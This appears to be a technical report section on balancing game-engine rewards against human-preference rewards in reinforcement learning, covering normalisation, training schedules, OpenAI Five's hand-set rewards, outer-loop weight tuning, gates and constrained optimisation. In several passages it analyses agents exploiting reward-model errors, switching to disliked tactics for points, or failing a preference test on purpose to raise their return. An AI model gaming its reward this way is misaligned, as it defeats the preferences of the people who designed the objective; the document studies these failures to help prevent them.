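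Scaling does not undo discounting either. With γ = 0.99, the preference's spread at the first step was about 1/75,000 of the points' spread. Scaling with a single divisor for all steps makes the preference about 14 times larger relative to the points, but the points' spread is still more than 5,000 times the preference's. The developer needs a separate value head for the preference with a discount factor near 1, which Burda and colleagues' two-head design allows.

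### Rare rewards and amplified noise

Suppose a preference model gives a reward of 1 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest. About 60% of batches of 50 episodes then contain no reward. Across all episodes, the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.0995, so standardising turns the 1 into about +9.95 and each 0 into about −0.10. Every action in the rare episode then receives an unusually large update, including actions that had nothing to do with the reward. PPO limits how much the probability of an action can change in one update, which reduces the damage but also limits what the agent can learn from the rare success.

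Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that a running normaliser cannot produce a value larger than

√[(1 − β) / β]

where β is the weight given to the newest observation. With β = 0.0001 the bound is about 100, and with β = 0.02 it is 7. A larger β therefore makes a sudden large reward less disruptive, but the statistics then depend on far fewer observations.

A nearly constant reward causes the opposite problem. If a preference model scores almost every episode close to 0.8, with random errors of 0.02, dividing by the standard deviation makes those errors 50 times larger. They then count as much as the points, although they contain no information about what people like. Abdolmaleki and colleagues' method has the same weakness. Even if a reward's action values differ only because of estimation error, the algorithm lowers the temperature until that reward's influence reaches its limit.

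Rescaling can also amplify noise as training succeeds. Schaul and colleagues warn that dividing prediction errors by their own spread keeps enlarging the remaining errors as the value function improves. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes a similar effect in language-model training. As the policy approached the best achievable score, normalising the advantages in each batch inflated small remaining differences. Without this normalisation, the model reached a comparable training reward and did better on validation problems.

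Results from games are mixed. The exploration study *DEIR* (2023) found that normalising advantages sped up learning in the simple grid worlds of MiniGrid. In the more varied ProcGen games, it helped early exploration, but the agent occasionally got stuck with a poor policy. Batch size may also matter, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the mean and standard deviation of a small batch are noisy.

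A minimum divisor prevents the worst amplification. Schaul and colleagues never divide by less than the noise level of an untrained value network, typically about 0.01. For a preference reward, a developer could use the typical disagreement between several reward models trained on the same comparisons as the minimum.

A minimum divisor can't make a poor reward model informative, however. Nayak and colleagues still had to choose λ after normalising both rewards. When they had fitted the reward model to comparisons alone, doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the robot's distance from obstacles from 1.82 to 1.78. When they had also penalised large or abrupt rewards, the same doubling increased the distance from 1.80 to 2.05. These changes are small relative to the variation between runs, but like the annotators' choices, they suggest that two rewards with equal spread can differ greatly in quality.

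### Subtracting the mean

Standardising also subtracts the mean, which can change the agent's incentive to stay alive. In the 1,000-step example, suppose the agent can die. Before standardising, it earns 300 points on average by surviving to the end and 120 by dying at step 400. If the developer subtracts the average of 0.3 at every step, both totals become 0. An agent that can score only 0.2 per step during a difficult stretch now loses 0.1 for each step it survives, so it does better by dying.

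*DEIR* subtracts a running mean from its exploration bonus, while Burda and colleagues and *BYOL-Explore* (2022) only divide by a standard deviation. Division avoids the problem because it keeps the sign of every reward. Subtracting the mean from the advantages is also safe, because adding a constant to every advantage doesn't change the average gradient.

There is still a reason to remove the mean from the rewards. Schaul and colleagues point out that when every reward has the same offset, the value function has to learn how long the episode will last, and this can dominate everything else it learns. In *Skiing*, which gives a large negative reward at each step, the value function's predictions could take 500 million frames to become accurate on average. Schaul and colleagues addressed this by starting the value function's output at the average return. This speeds up learning without changing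 the reward, so it is better than removing the mean when episodes vary in length.

### Moving statistics

An agent's rewards change as it learns, so if the developer divides each reward by its current spread across episodes, the objective changes too. In the earlier case, natural play scores 280 points and frantic play 300, so the objective favours natural play only if λ is above 10. The table shows the equivalent λ when the developer divides the rewards this way.

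| Share of episodes with natural play | Spread of points | Spread of preference | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.5 | 1.00 | 17.5 |
| 90% | 15.4 | 0.60 | 26 |
| 99% | 14.3 | 0.20 | 72 |
| 99.9% | 14.2 | 0.06 | 225 |

As the agent adopts the style people like, the preference reward varies less, so the scaling gives it more weight. By the time 99.9% of episodes are natural, the weight λ is 13 times its starting value. The agent then has a much stronger incentive to exploit errors in the reward model, even though it already plays as people want.

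A single extreme reward can also shift the balance. The score counter in *Asterix* resets when it reaches a million, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. In Schaul and colleagues' tests, PopArt's scale jumped after these resets and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed. Their own method, which uses statistics from all of training, stayed stable.

In a mixed objective, a spike like this would temporarily let the other reward dominate. Suppose the engine reward normally has a standard deviation of 1, and the running average gives the newest batch a weight of 1%, as in *BYOL-Explore*. One batch with an average squared reward of 10,000 raises the divisor to about 10, which cuts the engine reward's influence to a tenth of its usual level. The effect takes about 460 batches to fade.

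Statistics computed over all of training change less, but they include early play that may no longer be relevant. A developer can also measure both spreads on a fixed set of episodes and then freeze them. λ then keeps its meaning, but the scaling no longer adjusts automatically.

### Equal spread is a choice of priorities

Giving both rewards the same spread involves a judgement about how much each one matters. Suppose natural play always scores 280 points, frantic play always scores 300, and the agent plays each style half the time. After standardising, frantic play gets +1 for points and −1 for preference, and natural play gets the reverse, so the two styles tie. They would still tie if natural play scored 200 points less than frantic play instead of 20, or if people barely noticed the difference in style.

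Noise breaks the tie in favour of the more reliable reward. With the luck from the earlier example, the points have a spread of 17.5, the equivalent λ is 17.5, and natural play wins. If the preference model also made random errors with a standard deviation of 2 per episode, the spread of the preference reward would rise to about 2.2 and the equivalent λ would fall to 7.8. Frantic play would then win, even though its score and people's opinion of it had not changed.

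Normalisation can therefore recover a lost signal when the objective already favours the behaviour people like. Normalising the targets of separate value heads is the most cautious option because it doesn't change the objective. Scaling the rewards or advantages has a stronger effect but also changes λ. If the objective itself is wrong, scaling corrects it only by accident, as it did when λ ended up above 10. The developer has to find out whether people would accept losing 20 points per episode for natural play, which can't be determined from either reward's standard deviation.

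## How should the weights be set and changed during training?

After rescaling the two rewards, the developer still has to decide how many points natural play is worth. The developer can set this weight by hand, change it on a schedule, or let a second learning process adjust it.

### Hand-set weights in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game *Dota 2* in April 2019, learned from hand-set rewards for 21 kinds of event. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list them all. The goal was to win, but a match takes about 45 minutes and 20,000 decisions, and the result alone gives little information about which decisions helped. They therefore added rewards for things that human players generally consider good. They chose the weights once, from team members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes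 later. The main ones were:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
| Losing the courier, which carries items | −2 | Whole team |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | One hero |
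| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | One hero |
| Each unit of experience gained | 0.002 | One hero |

These numbers do not rank the events by importance. The weight for killing an enemy is negative only because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and Berner and colleagues wanted to reduce the total reward for a kill. Destroying a barracks earns more than winning, although the agent destroys barracks only in order to win.

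Heroes grow much stronger during a match, so the same behaviour earns far more reward late in the game. Berner and colleagues report that without a correction, learning focuses entirely on the later stages because the rewards there are larger. They multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by a factor that shrinks with the game time T:

ρ′ = ρ × 0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

After 45 minutes the factor is about 0.1, so a barracks is worth 0.6 while a win is still worth 5. The same growth would unbalance a mixed objective. If the engine reward grew tenfold during a match and the preference reward did not, a λ that balanced them at the start would be ten times too small at the end.

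They also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, which makes the game zero-sum. As a side effect, score ticks that both teams collect cancel out, so they give neither team a reason to prolong the match.

Even with carefully chosen weights, the total reward did not track winning exactly. Berner and colleagues found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero produced an agent that won about 55% of its games against the unmodified one. They believe training had missed this improvement because the total of the hand-set rewards stayed about the same. In a smaller experiment, they trained an agent with only the reward for winning or losing. It learned much more slowly but still came to beat a hand-programmed opponent consistently. The frequent rewards therefore sped up learning but were not necessary, at least for reaching that modest level.

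### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Berner and colleagues modelled their rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, a way of adding frequent hints without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell published the theorem behind it in 1999. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, summarises it: the best policies stay the same if the added reward is the discounted difference of a fixed potential. The potential, Φ(s), is a number that the developer assigns to each situation s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

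F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that begins in s₀ and ends after T steps in s_T, the intermediate terms cancel:

Σₜ γᵗF(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If every final situation has a potential of zero, the shaping rewards total −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy's return shifts by that same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Suppose the agent needs a key to open a door, and the developer sets Φ to 10 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, picking up the key adds 10 to the agent's reward and dropping it subtracts 10, so repeatedly doing both gains nothing. If the agent instead received an ordinary reward of 10 for each pick-up, repeating that loop would be the best strategy in the game.

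Ordinary engine rewards usually lack this property. A tick reward favours policies that make episodes last, and a death penalty of 500 also changes the order of policies. With a potential, an agent in situation s loses Φ(s) whether it dies or wins from there, so no choice of Φ can subtract 500 for dying and nothing for winning.

Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not apply to OpenAI Five's rewards. For example, the agent keeps the reward for earning gold even after it spends or loses the gold. The health reward is closer to a potential, because the agent loses that reward when it takes damage.

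For a mixed objective, potential-based rewards suit engine signals that serve only as hints. If the developer cares about winning and natural play, rewards for keys, gold and progress can all be potential-based, which leaves only one trade-off to set, between winning and style. The preference reward should not be potential-based if it is part of the goal, because it would then have no effect on which policy is best.

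Potentials also don't remove noise. If the potential is the score so far, the agent receives each point as it is scored and loses the total at the end. In the earlier 1,000-step example, that deduction would be about 300 points with a standard deviation of 14.5, and it would arrive together with the preference reward of +1 or −1. A value function that takes the score as input can predict the deduction, but one without that input leaves as much noise as before.

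The cancellation can fail if the developer changes the weights during an episode. If the agent picks up the key while the hint has a weight of 1 and drops it after the weight has fallen to 0.5, it keeps half the reward. Changing the weight only between episodes avoids this. Bahrpeyma notes that the classical guarantee covers fixed potentials, whereas many current methods revise their hints throughout training, and that it is still unclear how the speed of revision relates to the stability of learning.

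### Team spirit as a schedule

OpenAI Five's heroes learned partly from their own rewards and partly from their team's. Berner and colleagues called the balance "team spirit", τ, and computed the reward of hero i as

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where ρᵢ is the hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the average over all five heroes. Suppose one hero earns 100 gold, worth 0.6, and the others earn nothing. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.456 and each teammate 0.036. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.12.

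Berner and colleagues wanted heroes to act for the whole team, which means τ = 1. But a hero that shares every reward also receives credit and blame for what its four teammates do, which adds noise to its updates. The researchers therefore started τ at 0.3, so that heroes would first learn to fight individually, and raised it to 1 during training. In a later run that trained a new agent from scratch, they raised it to 0.8, starting after about 13 days.

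Short experiments partly support this schedule. A team spirit (τ) of 0 worked best at the very start, and 0.5 worked best at the highest skill levels the researchers tested. Those levels were far below the skill of the agent that beat the champions, so it remains a hypothesis that τ = 1 is best late in training. The researchers also tried picking τ at random for each game and telling the agent its value, but soon decided that this wasn't helping.

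The timing of the schedule may have mattered. In the later run, a powerful item that heroes drop when they die caused the agents' performance to decline. The original run had introduced the item only after τ reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that passing the item between heroes makes rewards more variable, which would do less harm when the team shares all rewards.

Changing the discount factor also changes the balance between rewards. Berner and colleagues expressed discounting as a time horizon, and a reward one horizon away counts for about 37% of its value. During the original run, they lengthened the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds. That change raises the amount a win ten minutes away adds to the return from about 0.0002 to about 2.4. A longer horizon would also give a preference reward at the end of a match more influence, even if λ stayed the same.

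The team spirit schedule started with an objective that was easier to learn and moved towards the one the developers wanted. Knox and Stone's experiments also moved towards the intended objective by reducing human influence over time, since the task reward was the whole goal. When the human preference is part of the goal, the schedule has to end with the preference at its intended weight.

### Three schedules for a lasting preference

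A developer can let the engine reward dominate at first and then fade it out, keep the engine reward constant while raising λ, or train in separate stages. These choices lead to different final objectives. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which natural play lowers the score by 20 points and the objective favours it only when λ is above 10. In the table, p is the fraction of training completed.

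| Schedule | Reward during training | Reward at the end | Objective favours natural play after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine reward fades linearly | (1 − p)e + ph | h | 91% of training |
| Engine reward fades exponentially | exp(−5p)e + [1 − exp(−5p)]h | Almost entirely h | 48% |
| Preference weight rises to 20 | e + 20ph | e + 20h | 50% |
| Two stages of equal length | e, then h | h | 50% |

The linear fade is less even-handed than it looks because its effect depends on the ratio of the weights, p / (1 − p), which is only 1 at the midpoint and passes 10 near the end. By then, in a run of 1,000 episodes, the agent would have about 90 left to change its style. If the developer standardised both rewards first, the change would come at a different point, so the shape of a schedule means little unless the scales of the rewards are also known.

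Fading the engine reward to zero also removes the agent's incentive to score. This is reasonable if the preference model already penalises bad play, but if it judges only style, the agent may learn to play in the preferred style and still lose. Raising λ to a fixed value keeps the points in the objective, but the total reward grows as λ rises, which can disturb learning unless the developer rescales the sum.

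### Fading out the engine reward in ALIGN-GAP

*Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested the first of these schedules on agents that had already learned to score well. Its method, ALIGN-GAP, trains a reward model to score clips from ten episodes of play in the desired style above clips of the agent's own play. No person compares the clips, because the method assumes that the play in the desired style is always better.

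They then adjust the reward model's score, R, to concentrate on what the agent has yet to learn:

h(τ) = R(τ) − R(τ′)

Here τ is a clip of the agent's current play, and τ′ contains the same situations with the actions the original agent would have chosen. The reward is zero when the two agents act alike, so the agent earns nothing for behavior it already had. Over a million steps, the training reward moves linearly from the engine reward to h.

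Most tests used three simulated bodies that learn to move: a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, a walker and a hopper. The "humans" were other agents, which Liu and colleagues trained on the same engine reward but with different weights on staying healthy, moving forward and saving effort. The table shows the engine return for HalfCheetah, which was 103 for the original agent. The abrupt switch replaced the engine reward with the unadjusted reward model's score all at once.

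| What the target agent's reward emphasised | Target agent | Abrupt switch | ALIGN-GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for moving forward | 2.2 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| No cost for effort | 125.3 | 110.7 | 124.9 |
| Ten times the reward for moving forward | 105.3 | −0.1 | 104.4 |
| Ten times the cost for effort | 114.7 | −0.5 | 107.4 |

In two of the four cases, the abrupt switch destroyed nearly all of the agent's ability to move. It did little visible harm in the first case, but the target agent hardly moved in that case either.

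ALIGN-GAP differs from the abrupt switch in both the adjusted score and the gradual change, so Liu and colleagues also removed each separately. They ranked nine agents by how closely each matched the target agent under the target's own reward. Over 12 tests, the full method's average rank was 1.25, compared with 2.9 without the adjustment and 5.4 without the gradual change. The gradual change seems to have mattered more, though ranks don't measure how large the differences were. On HalfCheetah, linear and exponential schedules gave similar results.

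Liu and colleagues did not compare the schedule with a constant mixture of the two rewards, so the agent may have kept its skills because the reward changed slowly or because it received some engine reward for most of the extra training. They argue mathematically that the intermediate rewards are, on average, at most two-thirds as far from the engine reward as the final reward is. But on any path that moves steadily away from the engine reward, the intermediate points are closer to it than the endpoint is. The argument explains why each change is easier to absorb, but it does not show that the agent should end up with a better policy.

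Liu and colleagues' Atari results show what can happen when the engine reward fades out completely. They sorted recordings from a public dataset into styles and used ten episodes of each as the target. In *Pac-Man*, the original agent scored 2,252, and one target style averaged 148. After alignment, the agent scored about 282. This is a success by the study's measure, because the agent's score moved close to the target's, but a developer who wanted a strong player with a recognisable style would see it as a failure. Liu and colleagues also note that a similar score does not prove a similar style.

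### Starting from recorded play in Bleeding Edge

Developers can also leave out the engine reward if the agent learns basic skills from recordings of people. Jelley and colleagues did this in *Bleeding Edge*, where they wanted an agent to run to one of three launch pads. They first trained a network to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded play, after which the agent reached a launch pad in 56% of attempts. Training it further to imitate 300 successful runs raised this to 89%, with the successes spread fairly evenly over the three pads.

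They then ranked the agent's runs by a rule that put the chosen pad first, any other pad second and failure last, with faster runs ahead of slower ones. A reward model fitted to about 100 comparisons from this ranking predicted over 90% of the remaining comparisons. In the final stage, the agent played 9,600 episodes and learned only from the reward model's score for each run, so engine rewards could not drown out the preference.

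This arrangement worked because the preference covered the whole task. The ranking penalised failed and slow runs, which an engine reward would usually do too. The result doesn't show that a judgement of style alone would preserve an agent's skill. The comparisons also came from an error-free rule, whereas human judges would add noise.

An earlier training stage can also limit what the agent learns in a later one. The agent learned to go left almost every time, but when Jelley and colleagues trained it to go right, it succeeded only about 40% of the time after a day. They traced the problem to its imitation of the 300 successful runs, after which it rarely reached the right-hand pad from the starting points on the right. Half of all episodes began there, but only 1% of its successful runs to that pad did, so the agent had almost no successes to reinforce in those episodes.

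They addressed this by adding an imitation stage before the final stage of training. They used the reward model to pick the best 20% of the runs they had ranked, and trained the agent to imitate those runs. The agent then learned to reach the right-hand pad within the same training budget. Training on a preference for an unusual style could fail for the same reason if the agent rarely plays that way. Increasing λ would then only scale up a reward that the agent almost never receives.

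### What an agent can lose after a switch

An agent can lose a skill after its reward changes for two reasons. The new objective may not reward the skill, in which case the agent is right to abandon it. Or the new objective may still depend on the skill, but the agent forgets it while learning something else. ALIGN-GAP's *Pac-Man* agent may be an example of the first. The HalfCheetah agents that stopped moving after an abrupt switch look like the second, since their targets moved well.

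Liu and colleagues attribute this forgetting to the gap between the action values the agent has learned and those that fit the new reward. In the 1,000-step example with γ = 0.99, a typical situation early in the episode has a value of about 30 points. If the developer replaces the points with a preference reward worth at most 1, nearly all of that 30 is wrong. The estimates for different actions fall at different speeds, and the resulting errors can easily exceed the preference the agent is supposed to learn. For a while, the agent chooses whichever action's estimate falls most slowly.

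Separate value heads reduce this problem. If one head predicts the engine return and another predicts the preference return, the developer can change λ without making either prediction wrong for the agent's current policy. The heads only have to adjust as the policy gradually changes. The preference head can also start learning while λ is still zero.

The developer can also limit how much of the network changes. Jelley and colleagues trained only the final layers during the later stages, and they think this is why they didn't need a penalty for moving away from the earlier policy.

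Berner and colleagues used a more general procedure for introducing changes. When they gave OpenAI Five control of a new action, they slowly raised the share of training games that used it from 0% to 100%. If the agent's skill fell, they went back and raised the share more slowly. They had previously introduced an action all at once, and the agent used it badly, then adapted its whole strategy to games in which that mistake was common. A developer could raise λ in the same gradual way, but would have to monitor the agent's style as well as its win rate.

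An agent can lose a preferred style just as easily if its final training stage rewards only points, for the same reason that frantic play returned as λ decayed in the earlier example. The final stage therefore has to keep the preference reward, even if an earlier stage has already taught the style.

### Letting an outer loop choose the weights

Berner and colleagues became sceptical of manual tuning after they changed the learning rate repeatedly in the days before a tournament, which the agent lost. They concluded that automated systems should make such choices. An automated system for reward weights needs an inner loop, in which an agent learns from the weighted rewards, and an outer loop, in which a program changes the weights according to some measure of how good the resulting agent is.

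Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, built such a system for a capture-the-flag mode of the shooting game *Quake III Arena*. They trained 30 agents at once, and each had its own weights on the points that the game awards for events such as capturing a flag. For an agent with weights w, the two objectives were

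inner: maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ w(ρₜ)]

outer: maximise P(the agent's team wins)

where ρₜ is the game points at step t. The agents played with and against each other, and the program estimated their skill from the results. It regularly replaced weak agents with copies of stronger ones, after making small random changes to the copied weights and learning settings. Because this happened throughout training, the method produced a schedule as well as a set of weights.

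The agents with evolved reward weights won more often than strong human players. Agents with hand-tuned weights stopped improving before they reached that level, and agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. But the successful agents also had a different network with a more elaborate memory, so the evolved reward weights may account for only part of their advantage.

*Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) gives the outer loop finer control. It adds a hint f to the true reward r and learns a separate weight z for each combination of situation and action:

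r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + z(s, a)f(s, a)

The agent maximises the return from r̃, while the program adjusts the weights to maximise the return from the true reward r alone. The program therefore has to estimate how a change in the weights would alter the agent's policy, and how the new policy would affect the true reward. A hint can then have a large weight where it helps and almost none where it misleads.

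*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) uses a constraint to adjust the balance between rewards. The method is meant for exploration bonuses, such as the one Burda and colleagues used, which help in some games and do harm in others. The agent maximises the mixed reward, but its game score must equal that of the best policy trained on the score alone, a condition the algorithm only approximates in practice. The agent matched one with the bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the bonus helps, and one without it in *James Bond*, where the bonus does harm. Tests on 61 Atari games showed the same pattern.

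In all three methods, the outer measure defines success, so the choice of measure matters more than the choice of algorithm. If the outer measure is winning or points, the outer loop will keep a preference reward only where it helps the agent win or score. In the example where natural play scores 20 points below the best, the evolving population would shift towards weights that lead to frantic play. The learned weights would cancel the preference wherever it lowers the score. The constraint would rule out natural play altogether because of the 20-point gap.

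The outer measure has to include human judgement to protect a preference, and that takes far more time to collect than game results. The game produces its score and winner automatically, but a person needs at least a minute to watch and compare two 30-second clips. The table gives rough estimates based on that figure.

| Method | Outer measure in the original | What human judgement would have to supply | Approximate cost |
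|---|---|---|---|
| Population of agents | Match results | Comparisons between agents in every round of selection | 25 hours per round for 15 pairs of agents with 100 comparisons each |
| Learned weight for each situation and action | Return from the true reward | Judgements of the current agent at every update of the weights | 1,600 hours for 1,000 updates with 96 comparisons each |
| Constraint | Best score without the bonus | A reference agent that people like, and regular checks against it | About 7 hours per check with 400 comparisons |

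Fifty rounds of selection in the population would take 1,250 hours. The developer could use the reward model instead of people with almost no effort, but the outer loop would then favour agents that exploit the model's errors, so people would still have to check the results occasionally.

An outer loop with a single round takes far fewer resources. The developer trains five agents with fixed weights, for example λ = 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40, and records how many points each one earns. People then compare each of the last four with the λ = 0 agent, which had no preference reward. At 100 comparisons per agent, this takes 400 comparisons, or about 7 hours. The developer can then see how much people like the style at each weight and how many points the agent loses, and can choose between actual agents instead of guessing at a weight. Most of the resources go to computing, because the method needs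 five complete training runs.

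## Can gates and constraints do what weights cannot?

Under a fixed weight, an agent will violate the preference if doing so earns enough extra points. Suppose the developer compares the five finished agents and chooses λ = 20. Natural play then earns 280 + 20 = 300 and frantic play earns 300 − 20 = 280, so the agent plays naturally. Later it discovers that trapping opponents in a corner of the map, which people hate, scores 400. Trapping earns 400 − 20 = 380 after the penalty, so the agent switches to it. A λ above 60 would remove the incentive, but only until the agent found another disliked tactic that scored even more.

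The developer could make λ so large that no game score could make up for a disliked episode. If an episode has 1,000 steps and at most one point per step, λ = 500 is enough. But if the preference model gives graded scores between −1 and +1, an increase of 0.04 would then be worth 20 game points, even if people couldn't see the difference.

A gate turns the preference into a condition for being paid:

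R = Gᵉ if H ≥ c, and R = 0 otherwise

Here Gᵉ is the engine return for the episode, H is its preference score and c is the threshold. With c = 0, trapping earns nothing, however many points it scores. The table adds a brisk style that scores 295 points and that people dislike in 2% of episodes.

| Style | Average points | Episodes people dislike | Weighted sum, λ = 20 | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
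| Natural | 280 | 0% | 300 | 280 |
| Brisk | 295 | 2% | 314 | 289 |
| Frantic | 300 | 100% | 280 | 0 |
| Trapping | 400 | 100% | 380 | 0 |

The gate rules out frantic play and trapping, but it ranks brisk play above natural play. No number of points can make up for a breach, but an agent can still benefit from taking a small risk of one to earn more points.

An agent must also get a lower return when the gate is closed than when it is open. The *Horizon* agent loses 500 points when it dies, so its return for a fight can be well below zero. If a closed gate gave a return of zero, an agent about to die would raise its return by playing badly enough to fail the preference test.

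### Strict orderings and constraints

A strict ordering, also called a lexicographic objective, ranks policies by the preference first and uses points only to break ties. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that learn this way. One version estimates a separate action value for each reward. Applied to a mixed objective, it would keep the actions whose preference value is close to the best,

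Qʰ(s, a) ≥ maxₐ′ Qʰ(s, a′) − δ

and choose the one with the highest engine value, Qᵉ(s, a). The tolerance δ keeps tiny differences in preference from deciding everything. With a small enough tolerance, the agent in the example would play naturally, because natural play is the only style that nobody dislikes.

A constraint sets a limit on how often something may happen. Let C be 1 for a disliked episode and 0 for any other, and let d be the share of disliked episodes that the developer will accept. The agent maximises

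E[Gᵉ] − λ(E[C] − d)

and after each batch of episodes the algorithm adjusts λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d))

Here Ĉ is the share of disliked episodes in the batch, and η sets the speed of adjustment. The multiplier λ rises while the agent exceeds the limit d and falls while the agent is below it, so the developer chooses d and the algorithm finds λ. With d = 5% and η = 1, an agent that always traps its opponents raises λ by 0.95 per batch. After 113 batches λ exceeds 107, and brisk play becomes the better choice. Brisk play produces fewer disliked episodes than the limit allows, so λ then slowly falls until trapping becomes the better choice again. The best policy under this constraint uses brisk play in about 97% of episodes and trapping in 3%, and averages 298 points.

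An ordinary weighted reward cannot, in general, reproduce a strict ordering of objectives. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a single reward based only on the current situation and action can express a combination of objectives only if that combination is a weighted sum. This rules out strict orderings and objectives that count how many thresholds a policy reaches. The theorem does not cover an episode gate, because the gate depends on the whole episode. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), one fixed policy can be the best from every starting situation under a strict ordering, but constrained problems do not guarantee this.

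Skalse and colleagues prove that their value-based agent finds the right policy if the tolerance δ is smaller than the smallest gap between any two actions' values, but a developer can't know that gap in advance. For larger tolerances, they prove that the loss on the first objective is at most δ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 per decision could reduce the first objective by up to 1 in total, which is half the range of a preference score between −1 and +1.

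Skalse and colleagues tested lexicographic agents, which put safety first and reward second. In a grid with dangerous squares, where a random push moved the agent in one step out of ten, the safest agent never earned any reward. Two other lexicographic agents took slightly more risk and earned the most reward of all the methods tested. In a driving task, every method had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but the lexicographic agents still learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. If a developer put style first, an agent unable to learn the style would pursue points instead, whereas a closed gate would give it no reward.

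### Rules for game characters

The most relevant test of constraints in games is *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021), from the research lab of the game company Ubisoft. The agent had to reach a goal in a small arena while obeying rules about how it moved. The researchers first tried to enforce the rules with fixed penalties, testing seven weights per rule, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

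With one rule, to look at a marker 90% of the time, every weight produced an agent that obeyed, and many of these agents also navigated well. With a second rule, to stay out of lava, only 2 of the 49 weight combinations produced an agent that obeyed both rules and performed well. With a third, to avoid running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations produced an agent that obeyed all three and performed well. A finer search or longer training might have found a combination that worked, since each agent trained for only 3 million steps, but the 343 runs already used about a billion steps in total.

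Designers can then state each rule as an event and a rate. The program records 1 whenever the event occurs and 0 otherwise, and the designer sets the highest acceptable average. In the arena, the agent could spend at most 1% of its time in lava, 1% above the speed limit, 1% low on energy, 10% looking away from the marker and 40% off the ground. These limits mean the same thing whatever the scale of the main reward. To require an event, the designer counts the steps on which it does not occur. This avoids bonuses that the agent could collect by prolonging the episode.

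A multiplier can grow without limit if the agent takes a long time to learn a rule. To show the danger, Roy and colleagues told an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and replaced the rule with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. The multiplier had grown so large by then that the agent's value predictions diverged and its performance collapsed. They prevented this by making all the weights add up to 1:

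λₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(a₀) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)]

The algorithm adjusts the numbers zₖ, and the main reward gets whatever weight is left. If five rules and the main reward start with equal weights and one rule's z then rises by 5, that rule gets about 97% of the total weight. One rule can therefore dominate when necessary, but the updates stay bounded.

Because the weights have a fixed total, the five rules together took nearly all of it, and the agent learned to obey them but stopped trying to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues then made success a rule too, requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. Success is a sparse signal, so they also gave the frequent reward for moving towards the goal either its own weight or the success rule's, whichever was larger. With this "bootstrap constraint", the agent learned to reach the goal sooner than with the success rule alone, and it obeyed all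 five behavioural rules. The method also worked with four of these rules in a much larger world with buildings, tunnels and jump pads, where training took up to 50 million steps and the required success rate was 80%.

The rules all concerned events the engine can count. Constraining a preference in the same way would require an event such as "the preference model scores this episode below the cut-off", and the constraint would be subject to all of that model's errors.

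Swamping can also make a multiplier ineffective. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, applied multipliers to a car-driving model trained with GRPO. When they added the rewards and penalties before dividing by the joint standard deviation, a penalty's influence depended on its spread as well as its multiplier, as in the 1,000-step example. The multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet the model missed the target while its progress along the route kept improving. Standardising each reward and penalty separately before applying the multipliers made them effective.

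### When the gate stays closed

If an agent almost never passes a gate, most batches of episodes contain no reward, and the agent can't learn how to pass from them. Girgis and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem. The benchmark score for their driving model is a product, so a single at-fault collision or departure from the drivable area reduces it to zero. The model scored 0.651 after learning to imitate recorded driving. Training it directly on the gated score lowered this to 0.612, while constraints with separate standardisation raised it to 0.774.

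According to the paper, the hard gate hurt training because it removed the learning signal whenever the model broke any rule. It still did better than sums with equal weights, which scored 0.445 and 0.490. The constraints were not fully met either, since the model stayed on the drivable area in about 93% of scenes, short of the 99% target.

A developer can keep some signal by leaving the preference reward outside the gate:

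R = H + g(H)Gᵉ

The agent then learns from H even when g(H) is zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, uses this form with the correctness of an answer in place of H and rewards for good working habits in place of points. Its gate is soft, meaning that it opens gradually:

g(f) = f / [1 + exp(−f)]

The gate multiplies the reward by 0.05 when the correctness score f is 0.1, by 0.31 when f is 0.5 and by 0.73 when f is 1. A soft gate like this again lets extra points make up for a low score, though it takes many of them. If the same function were applied to a preference score, play that scored 0.1 would need about 12 times as many points as play that scored 0.9 to earn the same gated reward.

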